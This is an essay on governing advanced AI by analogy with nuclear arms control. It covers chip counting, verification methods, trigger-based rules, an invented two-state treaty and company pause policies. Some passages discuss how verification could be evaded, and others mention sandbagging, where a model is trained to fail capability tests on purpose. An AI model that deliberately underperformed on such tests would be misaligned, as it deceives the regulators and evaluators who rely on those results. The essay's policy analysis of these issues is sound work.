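The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognised five nuclear powers, and the other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The treaty came 23 years after the first nuclear explosion, but for most members it was an early rule because they had not built a bomb.

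In 1960 John F. Kennedy feared that as many as 20 countries might be able to build nuclear weapons by 1964. In 2023 nine countries had them, and only three of those had acquired them since the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect. Rosenthal and Stern, also extracted in AI Safety Fundamentals, caution that the treaty was only one reason so few countries acquired the weapons. Some countries relied on an ally's protection, and others faced sanctions or could not buy the equipment.

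Several writers want something similar for AI before dangerous systems spread. Kissinger and Allison proposed an agency like the IAEA. Ferguson wants the United States and China to stop models as capable as Mythos from spreading, and Hendrycks and colleagues would keep advanced chips away from terrorists and small hostile states, much as governments guard uranium. Maas (2019), in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, draws more cautious lessons from nuclear history. He argues that established norms can slow a weapon's spread and that organised groups of experts can prompt governments to control it, but that many military uses of AI will remain prone to accidents.

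The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep nuclear weapons away from third countries, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not require either to give up anything to the other. The comparison fits AI fairly well, because a terrorist who used a model to design a biological weapon would threaten both China and the United States. But a shared interest in stopping terrorists would not settle how far the two countries may go with AI themselves.

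The treaty's inspections also depend on materials that are hard to make and easy to measure. Countries declare their uranium and plutonium, and inspectors check the records, take samples, and use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved material. The IAEA assumes that a country needs about eight kilograms of plutonium for a first bomb. AI chips are also scarce and hard to make, but developers need fewer of them for a given capability as methods improve. The finished model is a computer file, which a thief can copy without removing the original.

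### When does an AI capability exist?

A nuclear test shows on a specific date that a country has the capability. The Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear power as a country that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. AI has no equivalent event. A company may test a model privately, and users may find new abilities months after its release or after connecting it to other software. In June 2026 Ferguson could write only that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 "may have matched" Mythos. Two governments that agreed to act as soon as a capability appeared could therefore disagree about whether it had appeared.

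The stages are also less distinct for AI. A bomb moves from a laboratory to a test site to an air base, while one AI model can answer customers' questions and search for software flaws on the same day.

Because private companies develop most advanced AI, officials may learn of a new capability late, and a treaty between states would work only if each could control its own companies. This difficulty is serious but not new. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) notes that governments already monitor private facilities continuously, including commercial power plants.

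Delaying regulation causes more problems when a technology has civilian uses. Nobody sold nuclear electricity in 1946, whereas companies around the world already depend on AI. Scharre and Lamberth compare a ban on military AI to a ban on industrialisation in the late nineteenth century. They think the closest precedent is the years around 1900, not the Cold War. States then tried to restrict particular products of industry, such as poison gas and submarines. That comparison supports narrow rules, some of which could come early, rather than one decision about the whole technology.

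A government can dismantle a missile, but because AI models are easy to copy, it cannot recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. For an openly published model, lock-in could come on the day of release, which would leave governments much less time to regulate an existing capability than nuclear negotiators had.

### What inspectors could count

McGuire considers any AI agreement with China impossible to verify. Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests this view is too pessimistic about large projects, although it may be right about small ones.

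Chips are the easiest part of AI to count. One Dutch company makes all the machines that print the most advanced designs, three companies make the necessary memory, and one Taiwanese company fabricates almost all the advanced processors. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate of 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide, of which researchers using public sources had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that about a million would remain unaccounted for after further work, enough for a hundred hidden clusters of 10,000 chips each.

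Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Cooling equipment makes large data centres recognisable, but small ones look like ordinary buildings. The table gives cluster sizes in H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit. The last two columns show how long each cluster would take to perform 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ calculations, the lowest and highest training limits in four proposed treaties. These times are based on an assumed rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second for each chip.

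| Chips | Power | What an outsider might notice | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large site, difficult to conceal | 7 hours | 9½ months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling plant, usually visible to satellites | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling equipment like that of many other buildings | 29 days | 79 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with no distinctive cooling | 9½ months | 790 years |

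Inspectors would therefore have a reasonable chance of catching a violation of the highest limit, but a government could break the lowest one by running a container of chips for long enough. The visibility estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a concealed site of between 10,000 and 100,000 chips. But the threshold for satellite detection comes from a single analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

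These figures are a reason to act early. If every new chip went straight from the factory to a monitored site, inspectors would have to search only for chips made before the agreement, and every month of delay adds to that stock. Violations also get smaller as methods improve. Suppose the computation needed for some dangerous capability halved every year. A project that needs 100,000 chips today would need 10,000 in a little over three years and 1,000 in under seven, and satellites would probably miss a project that small.

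Once inspectors have found a data centre, they have to learn what its chips are doing. Baker and colleagues describe six ways to check:

- security features inside the chips;
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure power use and similar signals;
- programmes for whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- ordinary intelligence work.

A rival could probably circumvent the first three until engineers develop them much further. The last three need little new technology, but a determined government might defeat them with a small, loyal staff. Baker and colleagues conclude that states could "eventually" verify rules on projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Their working paper has not had formal peer review, and many of the devices do not yet exist. McGuire could therefore be right about an agreement signed now but wrong about one signed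 in several years.

Inspectors could learn more easily from the hardware how much computation took place than what the resulting model could do. A new training method may exist only in a few researchers' heads. Software is also a problem, as it is with autonomous drones. Scharre and Lamberth point out that a government could update it after the inspectors left. Cold War negotiators faced a similar problem because they could not easily check which missiles carried nuclear warheads, so they limited whole classes of missile. A limit on computation would work the same way, but it would restrict harmless projects and miss dangerous models that need little training.

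The inspection trade-off applies to AI too, since a device that reads a laboratory's data could help a rival steal its model. Under several proposals, a machine that both sides had examined would analyse the data and report only whether the laboratory had complied. If this worked, it would remove much of the reason to refuse inspectors. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI as the inspector but call the idea speculative.

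### Thirty months of negotiation

Kissinger and Allison think that AI is moving too quickly for lengthy talks. The talks that led to the 1972 agreements took 30 months. A common measure of AI progress is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Anthropic (2026), in *When AI builds itself*, estimated that this length was doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, 30 months contain 7.5 doublings:

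2^(30/4) = 2^7.5 ≈ 180

If AI could complete 16-hour tasks when the talks began, it could complete tasks of about 2,900 hours, or 17 months of full-time work, by the time the two sides signed.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. METR, the research organisation that developed the measure, reported in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that the length of tasks AI can complete had doubled every 89 days since 2024, but about every seven months since 2019. Over 30 months, the faster rate gives a factor of about 1,200 and the slower one a factor of about 20.

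METR also considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its tests contain too few long tasks, so the calculation starts at the limit of the reliable measurements. The tests consist mainly of software work with clear goals, and a success rate of one half would be far too low for many jobs. Being able to complete tasks 180 times as long also does not make a model 180 times as dangerous. McGuire leaves out this difference when he writes that AI models are "doubling in capability every four months". Progress could slow if chips, electricity or money ran short, or speed up if AI took over more of the research.

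Even at the slowest of these rates, the subject of the negotiations would change before the parties finished, much as it did when the United States deployed multiple warheads during the missile talks. But agreements can take less than 30 months. The hotline took about six months from proposal to signature, which is one and a half doublings at the four-month rate. The final talks on the partial test ban lasted less than two weeks in July 1963, helped by a draft that was almost a year old.

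Verification equipment could take longer to develop than an agreement takes to negotiate. One of the simplest measures would be joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data centre, modelled on inspections under the American and Soviet missile treaties. Scher and Thiergart (2025) rate this as highly feasible within two years, or up to six doublings, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Governments could build and test such systems before agreeing on any limit, without slowing their own research.

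## Can a rule be agreed before a capability exists and take effect when it appears?

A legislature or a pair of states can adopt a trigger-based rule now, with duties that begin only when a stated condition is met. Governments that need years to build verification equipment could use such a rule to agree on a limit in the meantime. If the feared capability never arrives, nobody has given up anything. In the act-or-wait model, with a rival loss of 4 and a 70 per cent chance of lock-in, a trigger that went off in time nine times out of ten would reduce the expected loss due to waiting from about 7.3 to 1.8. A trigger that usually went off too late would reduce it much less.

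Rivals have written such rules before. In the Second London Naval Treaty of 1936, the United States, Britain and France limited new battleships to 35,000 tons but allowed themselves to build larger ones if a country outside the treaty did. In 1938 Japan, which had walked out of the talks, refused to reveal the size of its new battleships, and the three governments treated the refusal as a reason to raise their limit to 45,000 tons. Japan was in fact building ships of more than 60,000 tons. Most proposals for AI differ from this treaty in that the trigger would tighten a limit rather than loosen it.

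### The parts of a trigger

A rule that takes effect later needs a trigger, and its drafters have to choose what to measure. They could use an input, such as the computation used in training, which is fairly easy to estimate but only loosely related to danger. They could test what a model can do, which is more closely related to danger, but the result depends on the quality of the test. Or they could use an incident, such as a break-in, which is hard to deny but comes after some of the harm has occurred.

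They also have to decide who measures the capability and what a positive result requires, which might range from filing a report to halting training. Rivals must also settle whether one side's duty depends on what the other does. The rule needs a date for review or expiry, because a test that is difficult today may be trivial in two years.

Leicht doubts that anyone can yet write a good condition for triggering such a law. If an expert panel decides when the condition has been met, companies cannot tell in advance whether the law will cover them. If the condition is a precise test, a developer can train its model to fail on purpose (sandbagging). He adds that politicians get little credit for passing a law with no immediate effect. Better tests would help with the first two problems but not the third.

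### An invented agreement

Suppose states A and B both fear an AI model that can break into well-defended computer networks without human help. Neither has one yet. They agree on the following terms.

| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| Measure | A model succeeds in at least 50 of 100 simulated break-ins, drawn from a secret stock |
| Measurer | A joint team from A, B and a neutral country, working at the developer's site |
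| Duty | The developer keeps the model in secure facilities, and for six months neither state lets anyone train a more capable one |
| Rival's conduct | Either state may suspend its duties if the other does not prove compliance within 30 days |
| Review | The team replaces the tasks every year, and the agreement lapses after three years unless both states renew it |

A year later, a company in A finishes a new model and reports 46 successes in its own test. The joint team gets 54, which triggers the rule. The team tells B only that the model has passed the threshold, so that B learns as little as possible about A's technology.

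A disputes the result and claims that the team gave the model too many attempts. Both scores could have been obtained honestly, because a model that can complete 46 per cent of all such tasks would still complete 50 or more of a random hundred about one time in four.

While the dispute lasts, the company keeps the model in its secure facilities, but training elsewhere continues. Within three weeks the team repeats the test with 400 new tasks, using the number of attempts, time and tools that the agreement specifies. A model with a true success rate of 46 per cent would now have only about a 6 per cent chance of reaching half. This model succeeds in 212 tasks, or 53 per cent, so the six-month halt begins in both states. If A had refused the second test, B could have treated the threshold as passed and suspended its own duties after 30 days.

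The procedure can settle an honest disagreement about a score, but A still has a reason to start one. If A is eight months ahead, a six-month halt cuts its lead to two months, because B can keep training until its models are as capable as A's. Halting B too would preserve A's lead, but B would refuse to be held behind, as the Soviet Union did when it rejected a missile freeze in 1964.

B could also demand tests just to slow A down, so the agreement would have to limit how many B could request. Sandbagging is harder to prevent. To detect it, the team might need to retrain the model or examine its inner workings, which would expose more of the company's secrets than watching the model take a test.

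### Triggers that count computation

Most triggers in AI law use a compute threshold, because a developer can estimate the number of operations before training begins. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes two of these thresholds. President Biden's 2023 AI order covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ poses a "systemic risk". California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also use 10²⁶. At the rate assumed earlier, a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips would pass the EU threshold in about three days and the US one in about 29 days.

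The European threshold was partly reactive, since OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, already exceeded it. Exceeding the threshold also creates only a presumption of systemic risk. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold, and a developer above it can argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the developer may ask for another assessment after six months. This is a workable procedure for disputes, but it relies on a single body with authority over both the rule and the developer, and two rival states would have no such body.

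Caputo's main objection is that capability no longer depends mainly on the scale of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of data. By January 2025, leading companies were reportedly disappointed with their largest pretraining runs. One estimate put the world's supply of text at about 300 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, and leading models were already trained on about 15 trillion. Developers can also improve a model by giving it more time to compute its answers, which doesn't change the number the law uses. If pretraining stops being the main obstacle, more companies may also reach the frontier, making it harder for regulators to watch them all.

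Caputo acknowledged that experts disagreed about whether pretraining had reached its limits. The objection also applies to some laws more than others. SB 53 counts the computation a developer uses in the original training run and in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through rewarded trial and error. A developer therefore cannot stay under the threshold just by moving work from one stage of training to another. But SB 53 does not count the computation a finished model uses to answer.

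Thresholds based on money can go out of date too. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, point out that DeepSeek's cheap training run would have made this cut-off largely obsolete within months. Changing the figure would have required a new law. Winter and Bullock would let an agency define the most advanced models and update the definition. They accept, though, that legislators probably fixed the amount to reassure small companies.

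Two rival states would find it even harder to update the threshold, because both would have to consent. If they could not agree, the old threshold would stay in place and become less effective as training methods improved.

These thresholds are still a reasonable way to decide which companies must publish safety plans, since a mistake puts little burden on a large developer, but they are poor grounds for concluding that a dangerous capability has appeared or for requiring something as drastic as a halt in training.

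### OpenAI's "Critical" level

A company can set a rule that takes effect when a model reaches a given capability, because it can test its own models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defined a "Critical" level of cyber capability before any of the company's models had reached it. A model at that level could, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The framework called for OpenAI to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

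In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, its next model, had reached the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company declared on 1 September that the model had reached that level. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and OpenAI lets only a small group of testers use the model's full capabilities.

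OpenAI's advance definition had some effect, since the company applied it to a valuable product and restricted access, though it did not impose a long halt. But OpenAI wrote the definition, measured the capability and judged the safeguards itself. The 2025 framework also allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so competition could weaken those requirements even if the measurement was perfect.

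### Anthropic's conditional pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger safeguards as models reach specified levels of capability (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). In February 2026, the company dropped its promise to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

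A company that promises to pause only if it has a lead is least likely to pause in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is strongest. If two companies with equally good models both adopted Anthropic's condition, neither would pause, even if both would gladly have stopped together. A promise to pause if the other company also pauses would work better in that case, but each company would need a way to check that the other had paused.

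Anthropic later slowed down without a trigger. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no security incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

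The delay shows that a company in a race can hold back voluntarily, at least when it is doing well. The delay did not stop Anthropic from selling new products; the Bulgarian news site Actualno reports that the company had released two new frontier models earlier the same month. A voluntary delay gives competitors little assurance, because they cannot know in advance when Anthropic will slow down or for how long.

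### Prepare now, regulate later

Winter and Bullock propose that governments avoid heavy regulation for now but prepare to regulate well if they have to. They assume that AI could transform society within ten years, that nobody knows what form this will take, and that competent institutions take years to build. They therefore want governments to start testing models, collecting confidential reports and protecting whistleblowers now. They would spend almost unlimited public money on this, because they think even a 5 per cent chance of improving such a large transition would justify the cost.

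The burden on companies could be very small. A reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to each send the government an email every few months. By contrast, Winter and Bullock think that detailed rules based on predictions usually become outdated. Their example is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an American law on home taping that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete.

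A new president can also undo the kind of preparation Winter and Bullock recommend. Officials abandoned the reporting rule after President Trump cancelled Biden's order, so the government lost a cheap source of information before it could use it. Caputo warns that a government with the power to monitor AI closely could abuse it to violate people's rights. Preparation at home also does nothing to restrain a rival. And a well-informed government can still wait too long, unless it has decided beforehand what evidence would make it act. Winter and Bullock do recommend conditional rules as one way to keep regulation flexible, but most of their plan is about being able to act rather than when to act.

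### Proposals to pace the frontier

Other proposals would slow development itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) links its title to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from July 2026, and proposes three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states.

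Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones they had. Current models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could use an extra year or two to study these problems. This is a version of Collingridge's point that people learn about a technology's harms by having the technology. It also weighs against a very early halt, since the value of a delay depends on what people can learn during it.

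In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for American legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, companies would have to assess the risks of advanced models before training them or using them internally, and the government could block a model that failed independent tests. Companies would also have to meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable, and wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop its successors.

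Anthropic said it would try a 14-day wait on its own. That is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei suggested for everyone, as one would expect if waiting alone hurts a company more than waiting with others.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, calls for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) explains that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, beginning with the ability to reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI said its pause in September had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that common standards would let companies be careful without falling behind.

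OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, and better predictors have lower perplexity. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate, but like a compute threshold, it mainly tracks what a model learns in pretraining. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at cyberattacks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, so they would need a common unit. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes Sam Altman calling the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details "will matter a lot".

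### Objections to pacing

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry set the pace. He points out that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei called for a slowdown. A leader can gain from a limit that stops others from catching up, as the naval powers did between the wars. That risk is a good reason for governments to write the rules, which Amodei also wants, but it does not show that slowing down would be a mistake.

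In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi supports most of Amodei's principles but doubts that companies would follow their spirit. A company could write a risk report that satisfied the law but revealed little. He also says that Anthropic and OpenAI have not given outside evaluators full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property. If so, the inspection trade-off appears even between a company and evaluators it invited in, who are much less threatening than a rival state.

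Some legislators think slowing AI development is not enough. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed banning AI that is too powerful for people to control. Their ban would still need a test for when a model had become too powerful.

The limit on self-improvement is the hardest part to verify between states. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* notes that Amodei models this limit on the American and Soviet missile talks. Satellites could count missile launchers, but from outside, a data centre training a new model looks the same as one answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the building might be able to tell them apart, but China and the United States would each have to admit people the other trusted.

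The New Indian Express also sees a contradiction in asking the United States to slow down while widening its lead over China. It cites a model of a two-player race in which the leader pauses and the follower sprints to catch up. In that model, convincing the follower that a catastrophe would be damaging stops the sprint, but cutting off its chips does not. Amodei's essay devotes three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing incident information with China. Chip controls might still give the United States time to be careful, but they are unlikely to persuade China to join a slowdown.

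According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump refused the September proposal on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". Elon Musk, who supported Amodei, doubted that research would slow down but thought companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would delay deployment but barely change the race between laboratories.

### How much evidence is enough?

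Anyone who sets a trigger has to decide how much evidence justifies a duty. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by an international group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, calls this problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on limited evidence may adopt measures that turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence, a sudden jump in capability may leave them unprepared. The report mentions two ways to ease the dilemma. Safeguards can begin when new evidence of risk appears, and rules can require developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it.

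A rule can let a company proceed until somebody finds a danger, or it can make the company wait until tests show that proceeding is safe. Poor testing helps the company under the first kind of rule and delays it under the second. A government that worries about falling behind a rival will usually prefer the first kind, because a missing test result does not delay anyone.

Bommasani and colleagues (2025) argue in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* that governments should base their decisions on good evidence and use policy to produce it. They recommend encouraging tests before release, tracking harms afterwards, requiring companies to disclose more about their safety practices, and protecting outside researchers who look for flaws.

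*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that a high standard of proof can be used to delay regulation. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil-fuel companies in the 1980s called for more evidence while resisting regulation. AI companies control access to much of the information that would show whether their models are dangerous, and unprecedented harms are harder to document than familiar ones. A lack of proof may therefore reflect a lack of investigation. The paper lists 15 regulatory goals that would help governments and researchers find and study risks.

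Both papers argue that governments should require more disclosure now, and disclosure rules put a competitor at little disadvantage in a race. The papers differ mainly in emphasis, with Bommasani and colleagues more concerned with making policy follow sound science and Casper and colleagues more concerned with what happens before the science is settled. The tobacco comparison shows that companies can misuse demands for evidence, not that any particular fear about AI is correct. Amodei has made a similar point about his own side, and Lawfare quotes him saying that an honest search for evidence must be one that "could also turn up evidence of a lack of danger".

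Even with disclosure, A and B would still have to decide where to set their threshold. If they lowered it from 50 break-ins to 40, the first test would catch a model with a true success rate of 46 per cent about nine times in ten, instead of one time in four. But it would also catch a weaker model, with a true rate of 35 per cent, about one time in six. Better tests can reduce both kinds of error. A and B must still make a political choice about how many needless halts to accept for each dangerous model caught, and they will find it easier to make before either knows whose model will be tested first.
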